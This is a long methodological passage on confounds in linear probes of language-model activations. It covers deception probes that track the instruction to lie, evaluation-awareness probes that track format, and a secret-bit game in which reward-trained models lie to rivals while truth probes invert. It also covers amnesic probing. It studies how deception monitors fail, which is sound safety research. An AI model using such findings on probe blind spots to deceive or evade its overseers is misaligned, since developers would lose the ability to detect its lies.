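*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* describes a case where the method can work. Prompt length helps predict whether a model's program will pass its tests, but long and short prompts both produce passes and failures. The paper therefore removes the linear effect of prompt length from every dimension of the hidden states. Prompt length alone has an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe.

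Kumar used the same method to test whether deception probes only detect uncertainty. Lying might make a model less certain of its next word, which would raise the entropy of its predictions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between probe score and entropy was never stronger than 0.454, and regressing entropy out of the activations lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. Honest and deceptive answers overlapped considerably in entropy, so the regression could have detected a probe that relied on it.

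A linear regression removes only linear effects. If activations change sharply between 10 and 20 words and hardly at all after that, some information about length will remain. The method also can't remove a confound that nobody measured.

### Crossing the label with the confound

It is better to break the link in the data. In the invented dataset, the researcher could add short false answers and long true ones, so that each label occurs with each length. Suppose one probe reads only length and another reads only falsehood. They might flag these shares of each group as false:

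| Answers | Probe that reads length | Probe that reads falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| False and long | 95% | 95% |
| True and short | 5% | 5% |
| False and short | 5% | 95% |
| True and long | 95% | 5% |

The original dataset contains only the groups in the top two rows, where both probes are 95% accurate. On the other two groups, the length probe is 5% accurate and the falsehood probe is still 95% accurate.

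Most real probes fall in between, so it helps to calculate an effect for each property. The effect of falsehood is the flag rate for false answers minus the rate for true ones, averaged over the two lengths. The effect of length is the flag rate for long answers minus the rate for short ones, averaged over true and false answers. For the length probe, the effect of falsehood is 0 percentage points and the effect of length is 90.

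*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used this design to study probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova therefore had a language model rewrite chat messages as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. Her casual examples of evaluation were opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue dataset.

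One probe learned from the usual contrast between benchmark questions and chat messages, and another learned from all four groups. At layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, they classified these shares as evaluation:

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
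| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

For the usual probe, context has an effect of 2 points and format has an effect of 97. For the other probe, context has an effect of 96 points and format has an effect of 3. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat messages used in the usual training, so length can't explain the first result. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect.

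Some rewrites accidentally included answers, which hid part of the effect of format. Before Devbunova removed them, the usual probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites.

The usual probe clearly depends on format. Devbunova's conclusion that the other probe has learned to recognise evaluation is less clear, because its test prompts come from the same sources as its training prompts. Both groups of ordinary-use prompts started as chat messages from ShareGPT, while the evaluation prompts came from MuTual and three benchmarks. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise prompts derived from ShareGPT. It also classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although both are safety benchmarks.

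### Matched pairs and held-out sources

A matched pair contains two examples that differ in the label and as little else as possible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 such pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task and are similar in style, length and topic, but one presents the task as a test and the other as a user's request. According to the paper, the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. The pairs rule out topic and length, but some of the test prompts explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so the probe might still respond to those words.

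Pairs can also test a finished probe. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of patients' queries, compares how much the probe score moves when only the label changes and when only the wording changes. Changing the label moved the score 3.7 times as much as paraphrasing did for one label, and 6.2 times as much for another. The score moved in the expected direction in 94% to 99% of cases.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, combined pairs with several other checks. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Of the 1,200 conclusions, 600 were valid and the other 600 were copies of these with one edit that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, but a linear probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument that were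 not in its training set.

The probe might only have been detecting that edited sentences sound odd. To check this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, which are needed to tell whether a conclusion follows, and trained another probe. Its AUROC was still 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the matching probe that had the premises. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusion alone.

The probe without premises scored 0.933 when the edit negated the sentence, but only 0.592 when the edit swapped the roles of two things and kept the same words. The probe with premises scored 0.915 on the role swaps. The role swaps are therefore much better evidence that the activations carry information about validity.

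In a second task, an ant moves around a grid and the model judges whether a statement about the ant's final position is true. Each false position was the true endpoint of another ant's path, so true and false statements contained the same positions overall. A probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500. With the path included, the probe scored 0.704 on short paths and 0.581 on longer ones. These scores are lower than 0.964 but easier to interpret, because the statement alone was not enough to beat chance.

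Testing a probe on whole sources held out of training can detect whether it has memorised what its training sources look like. The reasoning study couldn't do this, because without LogiQA it would have had no deductive tasks to train on. It would have needed at least two benchmarks for each type, preferably with formats that overlap between types. For Devbunova's second probe, a test on new sources of casual evaluation and ordinary use would show whether it had learned more than the origin of its training prompts.

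### Scoring the confound and the surface of the text

Researchers can also directly measure how serious a confound is. In a brain-imaging study, *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, the confounds were sex and recruitment site. The study predicted alcohol misuse from the brain scans, each confound from the scans, and alcohol misuse from each confound. It then repeated these tests after regressing out the confounds and after balancing them by resampling.

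The same tests work for language models. If a probe can decode the confound from the activations and the confound predicts the label, the label probe could be using it. If the confound can't help predict the label, alone or in any combination with other features, it can't explain the score. Decoding a confound is not evidence that the label probe uses it, since activations contain a lot of information unrelated to any given label.

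Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only surface features checks for several confounds at once. Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions themselves, and compared probes that predicted correctness with a classifier given ten features of the visible answer, such as length, format and completeness. For a 4B model under strict grading, the surface classifier had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models' errors tended to be fragments and half-finished conclusions, which were easy to see in the text.

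Before the model had written anything, a classifier using four features of the task's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, also beat every probe. The activations may have contained more information than these features, but the probe scores could not show that.

Labels can create a confound. When Villuri and colleagues graded answers by keyword overlap, the surface classifier scored 0.870 and the probe 0.856. Keyword overlap depends on an answer's wording, so a probe that detects the wording can predict the grade without any information about correctness.

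### Deception or the instruction to deceive

Kumar's deception datasets contain a confound that is harder to see in the text. The deceptive examples have a system prompt that tells the model to lie, and the honest ones don't. The probes scored almost perfectly whether or not the model then lied, so they detected the instruction rather than actual deception.

The check for lying was rough because it only looked for the correct answer's exact wording. It counted one response that placed *South Pacific* in "World War II" as a lie because the answer key said "WWII". This hardly affects the conclusion, since the probe ranked nearly all responses to the deceptive prompt above the honest ones, whether or not the check counted them as lies.

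Kumar says the probes might detect either an intention to deceive or the type of prompt, and thinks the results favour the second explanation. False answers given under the honest prompt would complete the comparison, because a probe should flag these mistakes if it detects falsehood but not if it detects the instruction.

Kumar also tried to make the probes less dependent on style by adding training examples in pirate, formal, robotic and poetic styles. On four new styles, the mean AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.979 for the 4B model and from 0.921 to 0.983 for the 27B model. Most of the gain came from sarcastic and Shakespearean answers, because the original probes already scored at least 0.98 on childlike and slang answers.

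These gains of about 0.06 compare probes at the same layer, whereas Kumar's "recovery" from 0.485 for the 27B result does not. Training on varied styles made the probe more robust but couldn't separate deception from the instruction to deceive, because every deceptive training example still had that instruction.

### Correctness or the model's own judgement

A probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct may instead be detecting whether the model thinks the answer is correct. The two usually match, so accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't show which one the probe detects. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked for cases where they differ.

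Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four language models, using maths problems and questions about actors in films. For each question with both correct and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each at random. This controls for difficulty because each question has one answer with each label. Lu then gave the model each answer again and asked it to judge whether the answer was correct. Lu kept only questions on which both judgements were confident, and took the activations from the end of the answer, before the request for a judgement.

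The important comparison is between correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it accepts. A probe that detects correctness should score the rejected correct answers higher, while a probe that detects the model's judgement should score the accepted wrong answers higher.

Lu computed a direction by subtracting the average activation of wrong answers from that of correct ones. When Lu applied it to the other subject, it tended to rank wrong answers the model had endorsed above correct answers the model had rejected. This happened in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. The direction therefore followed the model's judgement when that conflicted with correctness, even though Lu had derived it only from correctness labels.

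Lu also calculated a direction for each property while balancing the other, in the same way as the two effects in the crossed design:

judgement direction = ½ · [(correct, endorsed − correct, rejected) + (wrong, endorsed − wrong, rejected)]

correctness direction = ½ · [(correct, endorsed − wrong, endorsed) + (correct, rejected − wrong, rejected)]

Each term is the average activation of that group. On conflicting cases from the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441, all below chance. After regressing out the length and probability of the answer, the judgement direction still scored higher than the correctness direction in all eight comparisons. On new questions from the same subject, the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight cases,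 Llama 3.1 8B on maths, where it also scored slightly higher than the judgement direction.

A direction balanced for judgement can still follow judgement. Balancing removes the average effect of judgement from the calculation, but the directions for correctness and judgement can still overlap. If judgement affects the activations much more than correctness does, even a small overlap can let judgement determine the ranking.

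*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's answer is correct from whether the model later commits to it or abstains. In Gemma 3 27B, the decision to commit or abstain explained 58% of the variance in the output of a probe trained to predict that decision, while correctness explained only 3% for a probe trained to predict correctness.

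Lu's result applies to questions that a model answers inconsistently but judges confidently, so it doesn't show how often correctness probes fail in ordinary use. Lu also used only differences between average activations, and a probe trained on equal numbers of examples from all four groups might still find a direction that separates correct from wrong answers.

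## What a fall or reversal between conditions shows

Lu's correctness direction scored below chance on answers that the model had misjudged. Natarajan and colleagues' standard deception probe also scored below chance, with an AUROC of 0.374 on MASK known facts. A probe's score can fall or reverse in a new condition for three reasons. The model may represent the property differently there. The experimenter may have trained a new probe for that condition. Or the probe may have been detecting some other property, which matched the label in the training data but doesn't match it in the new condition.

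A probe that scores far below chance in a new condition still detects something closely related to the label, but it ranks the examples in reverse. If the activations had no connection with the label, AUROC would be about 0.5. Multiplying every probe score by −1 turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9. Discovering the reversal requires labelled examples from the new condition, which someone running a monitor may not have.

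Accuracy can also fall for the simpler reason that the threshold no longer fits. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes truth probes trained on plain statements and tested on statements in chat format. The format shifted the scores up or down as a whole, but the AUROC was still 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. A threshold chosen on plain text could misclassify many of these statements even though the probe ranks them well. AUROC is therefore worth checking before any deeper explanation.

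### Lie detectors and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a lie detector that Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier that year. It consists of multilayer probes that classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on LLaMA 30B with statements about subjects such as animals and cities, then tested them on scientific facts. They also tested them on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The accuracies were:

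| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. They list several candidates, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed".

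About half of the negated statements are true, so a probe for "true and contains no negation" would label them all false and score about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negated statement the same label as the original, so it would be wrong wherever it had been right before and score about 18%. The observed accuracies of 37% to 41% lie between the two, so the probes seem to have partly ignored the negation.

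Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without truth labels. The training objective is for the probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with one close to 0 and the other close to 1. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one, although about half of each group were true. The probe had met its training objective almost perfectly by detecting the word "not", but it classified 55% of statements correctly as true or false.

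Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation for why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They approximate the activation for a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also separates true from false, but its sign depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

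For affirmative statements, the difference between the average true and the average false activation is 2(t_G + t_P). For negated statements it is 2(t_G − t_P). Suppose a probe uses t_G + t_P as its direction because it has seen only affirmative statements. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is then proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

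If the two vectors have the same length, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the ranking reverses. The probe's score can therefore fall to chance or below even when the activations separate true from false equally well in both conditions.

In Llama 3 8B, t_G had AUROCs close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. A direction that Bürger and colleagues learned from affirmative statements about cities worked on affirmative scientific facts but not on negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training data fixed this and also improved results on statements joined by "and" or "or".

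Levinstein and Herrmann had tried the same remedy with much less success, as the last column of the table shows. One likely reason is that negations made up only around 3% of their training data (550 negated statements added to about 16,000 others), while Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of each kind. The models, layers and types of probe also differed.

Negation is also unusually easy to balance. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that other properties that coincide with truth in a dataset will be harder to remove.

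### A game with a secret bit

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game that makes two possible meanings of a probe score easy to tell apart. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the user's message also assigns a letter to each value, and the model answers with one letter. The letters change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to produce.

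Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning. They got 1 point for a true answer to an ally and 1.5 points for a false answer to a rival, and lost 1 or 2 points for the wrong behaviour. Others only had an instruction to lie to rivals. Jayabahu then trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

Every trial has two labels that matter here:

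| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, bit 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, bit 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, bit 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a developer wants a truth probe and trains it on ally trials, where the model ought to be honest. The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical on all of these trials, so the training data can't determine which one the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, and it is the extreme case of a confound.

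### Why the two AUROCs add up to 1

A probe trained on ally trials to predict the true bit gets exactly the same inputs and labels as one trained to predict the prescribed answer. The two are therefore the same probe, with the same score s for every trial. On rival trials, its AUROC for the true bit is

A(truth) = P(s for a trial with bit 1 > s for a trial with bit 0) + ½ · P(tie)

The prescribed answer on rival trials is always the opposite of the bit. Trials with bit 0 become the positive examples and trials with bit 1 the negative ones, so

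A(prescribed) = P(s for a trial with bit 0 > s for a trial with bit 1) + ½ · P(tie)

Any pair of trials either has the higher score on bit 1, has it on bit 0, or is a tie. These three probabilities add up to 1, and each AUROC includes half of the ties. Therefore

A(truth) + A(prescribed) = 1

For example, suppose two rival trials with bit 1 have scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and two with bit 0 have scores of 0.3 and 0.9. There are four ways to pair a bit-1 trial with a bit-0 trial, and the bit-1 trial has the higher score in only one of them (0.4 against 0.3). The AUROC is therefore 0.25 for the true bit and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

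This follows from the labels alone. A developer who reports that a truth probe fell to 0.006 on rival trials could equally report that a probe for the prescribed answer scored 0.994.

### Training on both roles

Jayabahu's remedy is to add rival trials, labelled with the true bit, to the training data. The two labels then differ on about half of the examples. These are the AUROCs for the true bit at the final layer, on held-out rival trials:

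| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, reward-trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward-trained, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
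| Mistral 7B, reward-trained, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The reward-trained Gemma lied to rivals every time, and its ally-trained probe ranked nearly every pair of rival trials in reverse. The other probe recovers the bit perfectly from the same activations, so training did not teach the model to hide or discard the truth, though the ally-trained probe's score alone might suggest that it did.

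The probe trained on both roles also had about twice as many examples, 700 compared with about 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare the probes on equal numbers of examples. More ally trials could not have helped distinguish the two labels, which agree on all of them, but they might have changed which direction the training found. The experiment therefore shows that the bit is decodable on rival trials, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

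At the final layer of four reward-trained models, the cosine between the direction of the probe trained on both roles and that of the ally-trained probe was between 0.53 and 0.59, an angle of about 54 to 58 degrees. The probe trained on both roles is therefore not the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed, which would give a cosine of −1.

The bottom two rows show that the ally-trained probe doesn't have to reverse. The two AUROCs still add up to 1 for these models, but here the one for the true bit is high. These models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were bound to be false. A false-answer rate near 50% could be mistaken for partial deception, so Jayabahu recommends reporting the rate separately for each value of the bit.

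Whether a probe's ranking reverses can also depend on the layer. In the first run with the reward-trained Gemma, the ally-trained probe still ranked rival trials correctly in the middle layers, but its AUROC was 0.354 by layer 26 and 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. This is possibly because the later activations are closer to the answer the model is about to give. Because this model almost never broke the rules of the game, we can't tell from its answers whether the probe followed the prescribed answer or the model's own.

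Jayabahu also found an apparent effect of reward training that disappeared in models that followed the rules consistently. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 when the model had learned to lie through rewards and at least 0.985 when it was only instructed to lie. But the instructed model lied on only 73.5% of rival trials and gave the right answer on only 90.2% of ally trials. In eight pairs of other models that followed the rules on every trial, the probe scored 0.000 for both the reward-trained and the instructed model.

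### Labels that agree most of the time

Most datasets are less extreme than the game. Deception probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions can detect the instruction instead of the lie, as Kumar's did. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two labels agree, provided the deceptive instruction really calls for a lie:

agreement = ½ · [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

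With five wordings of the instructions, Gemma lied to rivals on 12.1% of trials under the honest instructions and 85.0% under the deceptive ones. The labels for instruction type and for whether Gemma lied agreed on 86.5% of trials, so only the other 13.5% could help show which of the two a probe detects. If the labels agree on 95% of trials, an experimenter needs about 500 trials to expect 25 on which they differ.

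Jayabahu trained probes to detect the deceptive instruction and checked whether they also gave higher scores to trials on which the model obeyed it and lied. Only two of the five held-out wordings had enough trials with lies and enough without to test this. The AUROC at the final layer was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so the scores did not reliably show which answers were lies.

### Frozen and refitted probes

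When experimenters compare prompts, models or stages of training, they can either train one probe and score it unchanged in every condition (a frozen probe) or train a new probe for each condition (a refitted probe), and this choice can determine the result.

Jayabahu showed this with an instructed Llama 3.1 8B and 15 wordings of the rule for rivals. The mildest asked the model to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and the strictest told it to lie on every request without exception. The model answered with the digit itself, and its weights stayed the same throughout. The frozen probe came from the ally trials of one wording. For each of the other 14, Jayabahu compared it with a new probe trained on that wording's own ally trials:

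| AUROC for the true bit on rival trials | Refitted probe | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Range over 14 wordings | 0.080 to 1.000 | 0.875 to 1.000 |
| Strictest wording | 0.080 | 0.986 |
| Median difference between wordings with similar lying rates | 0.335 | 0.025 |

The frozen probe's single direction ranks the rival trials well under all 14 wordings. The refitted scores, which suggest that the model reverses its representation of the bit under the strictest wording, can therefore be explained without such a reversal. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly under that wording, so testing them on more examples like their training data would not have revealed that their results differ on rival trials.

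The wording still changed the activations. Jayabahu measured how far they moved from the activations for the reference wording. From layer 16 on, they moved further on rival trials than on ally trials for all 14 wordings. A frozen probe is unaffected by changes that don't alter how its direction ranks the examples.

In another experiment, where the model had to work out the bit for itself, the frozen probe was the one that failed. For example, a prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first queue holds fewer. Jayabahu scored probes trained on both roles in the original game, unchanged, on this task. For the reward-trained Gemma, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task, again with both roles, reached 1.000 by layer 24. The gap is large, although the two sets of scores come from different subsets of trials and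 this model lied on only 23.5% of the rival trials.

A frozen probe tests whether a direction learned in one condition still works in another, which matters to anyone who plans to use the probe as a monitor. A refitted probe tests whether the same kind of probe can learn the label from the new activations, but only if its training data include labelled examples like those in the test. In the experiment with 14 wordings, the refitted probes were trained on ally trials and tested on rival trials, so their low scores are not evidence that the bit was no longer decodable on rival trials. In the queue experiment, the refitted probes had labels for both roles, so their high scores do show that the bit was decodable.

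Often both scores fall. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the scores of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The paper rejects treating the 0.078 between the final scores as a measure of how far the representation rotated and the remaining 0.072 as lost information. The frozen probe clearly became less suitable for later checkpoints, but a refitted linear probe can also lose accuracy because the information has moved into a form that no weighted sum can extract.

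### A reversal that may come from the model

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, argue that the representation itself can reverse. They paired yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with both possible answers and trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate the true answers from the false ones. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored false answers to new questions above true ones.

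Lampinen and colleagues recognized that the probe might have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, the same ambiguity as in the secret-bit game. So they added opposite-day prompts, labeled with the factual answers, to the training data and trained a new probe. They applied it at successive points in a conversation about whether the model is conscious. The probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly, but its ranking reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The same happened in a conversation where the model ends up describing itself as a god.

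Neither refitting nor a general failure of the probe can explain the reversal, because the probe stayed the same and still worked on the science questions. A plausible explanation is that the model's representation of these particular answers changed. But the opposite-day examples separate factual answers from expected answers in only one kind of prompt, so the probe could still be detecting something like "what the character in this conversation holds to be true", which matches the facts until the character starts making strange claims. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation sets up. Training a probe on labelled answers from such conversations could show whether the factual answer can still be decoded there.

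### How far the secret-bit result goes

The probe trained on both roles recovered the bit perfectly, but it may not have found information that the model uses. Jayabahu tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. At layer 32 of the instructed Gemma, the direction from this probe had much less effect on the answers than the direction from the ally-trained probe. On rival trials where the bit was 1, the share of true answers ranged from 36.5% to 52.4% with the direction from the probe trained on both roles, depending on the sign and strength of the steering, and from 16.1% to 92.9% with the ally-trained one.

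This fits the idea that the ally-trained probe follows the model's answer in later layers, but doesn't prove it. Jayabahu made the same change on every trial, so the direction may simply make the model more likely to answer 1. The pattern also depends on the layer. At layers 8 and 16, the two directions were nearly identical and had similar effects, while at layer 40 they were far apart and neither had much effect.

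A more basic limit is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe may be reading a copy of the input that the model has carried forward. The queue task provides a partial check. In an instructed Gemma, the probe trained on both roles stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was decodable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model first has to compute the bit. But in a second run, the model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and gave allies the right answer on only 73.3%. Three attempts to teach a model the queue task through rewards failed, so the most striking result, a probe score near 0 on a model that always lies, comes only from games where the prompt states the bit.

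The study has a single author and used one synthetic game with one-token answers, and its conclusions are untested on longer deception. Each test set had about 150 rival trials, and Jayabahu didn't keep the exact class counts needed for confidence intervals. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model doing so.

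## Removing the decoded information to test whether the model uses it

Steering with one of Jayabahu's probe directions had little effect on the model's answers, although that probe recovered the secret bit perfectly. Researchers can also test whether a model uses a property by removing the information about it and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. This test is necessary because models often contain information they do not use.

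### Models with no use for the property

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their training data, MultiNLI, has 392,702 pairs of sentences. They built a control dataset from the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this dataset, so it can't help a model classify the pairs. They built two more in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

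For comparison, they trained the same models on random samples of MultiNLI of the same size. They then froze all the models and trained probes on the tense and number datasets of Conneau and colleagues, where guessing gives 50%. For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the accuracies were:

| Property | Trained on a random sample | Trained on the control dataset |
|---|---|---|
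| Tense | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Subject number | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| Object number | 76.11% | 75.48% |

The largest difference across the four architectures was 2.6 points. The automatic tense labels agreed with those of Conneau and colleagues only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got into the control dataset. These few sentences seem unlikely to explain such similar scores.

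Most of the information came from the models' word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the same network started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. Even then, the probe did about as well on models trained on the control dataset as on the others.

In a synthetic version, the task was to determine whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* start with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings, and a probe could detect the *c* well above chance. This is not very surprising, since even random layers preserve a lot of their input.

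These experiments show that a property can be decodable even when it doesn't help in training. But they don't change anything inside the model, so they don't show whether a model trained on ordinary data uses tense.

### How amnesic probing works

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test that does. It has five steps:

1. Run labelled text through the model and store the activations at one layer.
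2. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
3. Remove from every activation the part that the probe reads.
4. Train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat step 3, until a new probe does no more than one point better than the majority baseline.
5. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the model and measure how its output changes.

Steps 2 to 4 are iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove gender from word vectors. The null space of a probe with weights W is the set of vectors h for which Wh = 0. Projecting an activation onto it gives the nearest vector in that set. For a probe with a single row of weights w, the projection is

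h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) · w

For a probe with several rows, none of which is a combination of the others, it is

h′ = (I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W) h

where I is the identity matrix. Each round can remove as many directions as the probe has rows.

The two-dimensional tense probe from earlier has w = (1, 2) and b = −3. Suppose the average past-tense activation is (2, 1.5) and the average present-tense activation is (1, 0.5). For the past-tense average, w·h = 5 and |w|² = 5, so the projection subtracts (1, 2) and leaves (1, −0.5). For the present-tense average, w·h = 2, so the projection subtracts (0.4, 0.8) and leaves (0.6, −0.3). After the projection, the probe gives every activation a score of −3, including these two.

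But the two averages still differ, so a new probe can use the remaining difference, which is why INLP repeats the procedure. In two dimensions, a second round would remove the remaining direction and send every activation to (0, 0). This would prevent any probe from recovering tense, but it would also remove all the other information that the rest of the model could use.

### What happened to BERT's word predictions

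Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, which learned to predict hidden words from context. They edited the 768-dimensional activations in its last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In their first experiment, the word was visible in the input, so BERT was right about 94% of the time before they erased anything.

They used two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. The second retrains the word-prediction layer on the erased activation together with the property's true label. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop. They call the second a selectivity control, but it tests whether the intervention is specific to the property and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure.

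| Property | Probe accuracy (majority) | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | After random removal | After erasure, with true labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 (11.44) | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 (13.22) | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 (31.76) | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 93.53 (86.09) | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
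| Phrase start | 85.12 (59.25) | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 83.09 (58.51) | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Accuracy before erasure was 94.12% for the first three properties and 94.00% for the others, which came from a different dataset. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object.

Phrase starts are the clearest case of information that is decodable but apparently unused. The probe beats the majority baseline by 26 points, yet erasing the information it decodes raises word accuracy slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21%. Gains of 0.2 and 0.3 points, reported without error bars, are not enough to support Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that phrase boundaries slightly harm the predictions.

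The best evidence that the model uses a decoded property is for coarse part of speech. Erasing it lowers accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowers it by fewer than 5. Adding the true labels after erasure brings accuracy to 97.26%, which is above the original. Adding labels to unedited activations also raised accuracy, by 3 to 4 points, so recovery means reaching about 97% or 98%, not just the original accuracy. Fine part of speech doesn't reach that level.

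The result for dependency labels is weak evidence that BERT needs them to predict words, although that conclusion may be right. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random already cuts accuracy to 12.31%. Only 5 points of the 87-point fall depend on which directions were removed. Adding back the true labels raises accuracy only to 73.78%, so the erasure must have destroyed a lot besides dependency labels.

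The random control also has a weakness in the other rows, because it matches the number of directions removed but not how much the activations change. On average, 264 random directions contain about 264/768, or 34%, of the variance, but the directions a probe finds may contain much more. A control that removed the same amount of variance would be fairer.

### The missing correlation

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance to the task. They give a Spearman correlation (which compares rankings) of "8.5", with p = 0.871. A correlation can't exceed 1, so this must mean 8.5%, or 0.085, and recalculating it from their table gives the same magnitude. But they calculated it from only six properties. With so few, a Spearman correlation has to be about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so this test could have detected only a very strong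 relationship.

The result also depends on how one measures accuracy and importance. Replacing raw accuracy with the probe's lead over the majority baseline changes the correlation with the loss in word accuracy to 0.77. Keeping raw accuracy but measuring importance as the extra loss compared with random removal gives 0.58. Neither correlation is significant, but they hardly suggest that accuracy and importance are unrelated. Belinkov also cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which a model's predictions tended to follow the properties that were easier to extract, as measured by description length.

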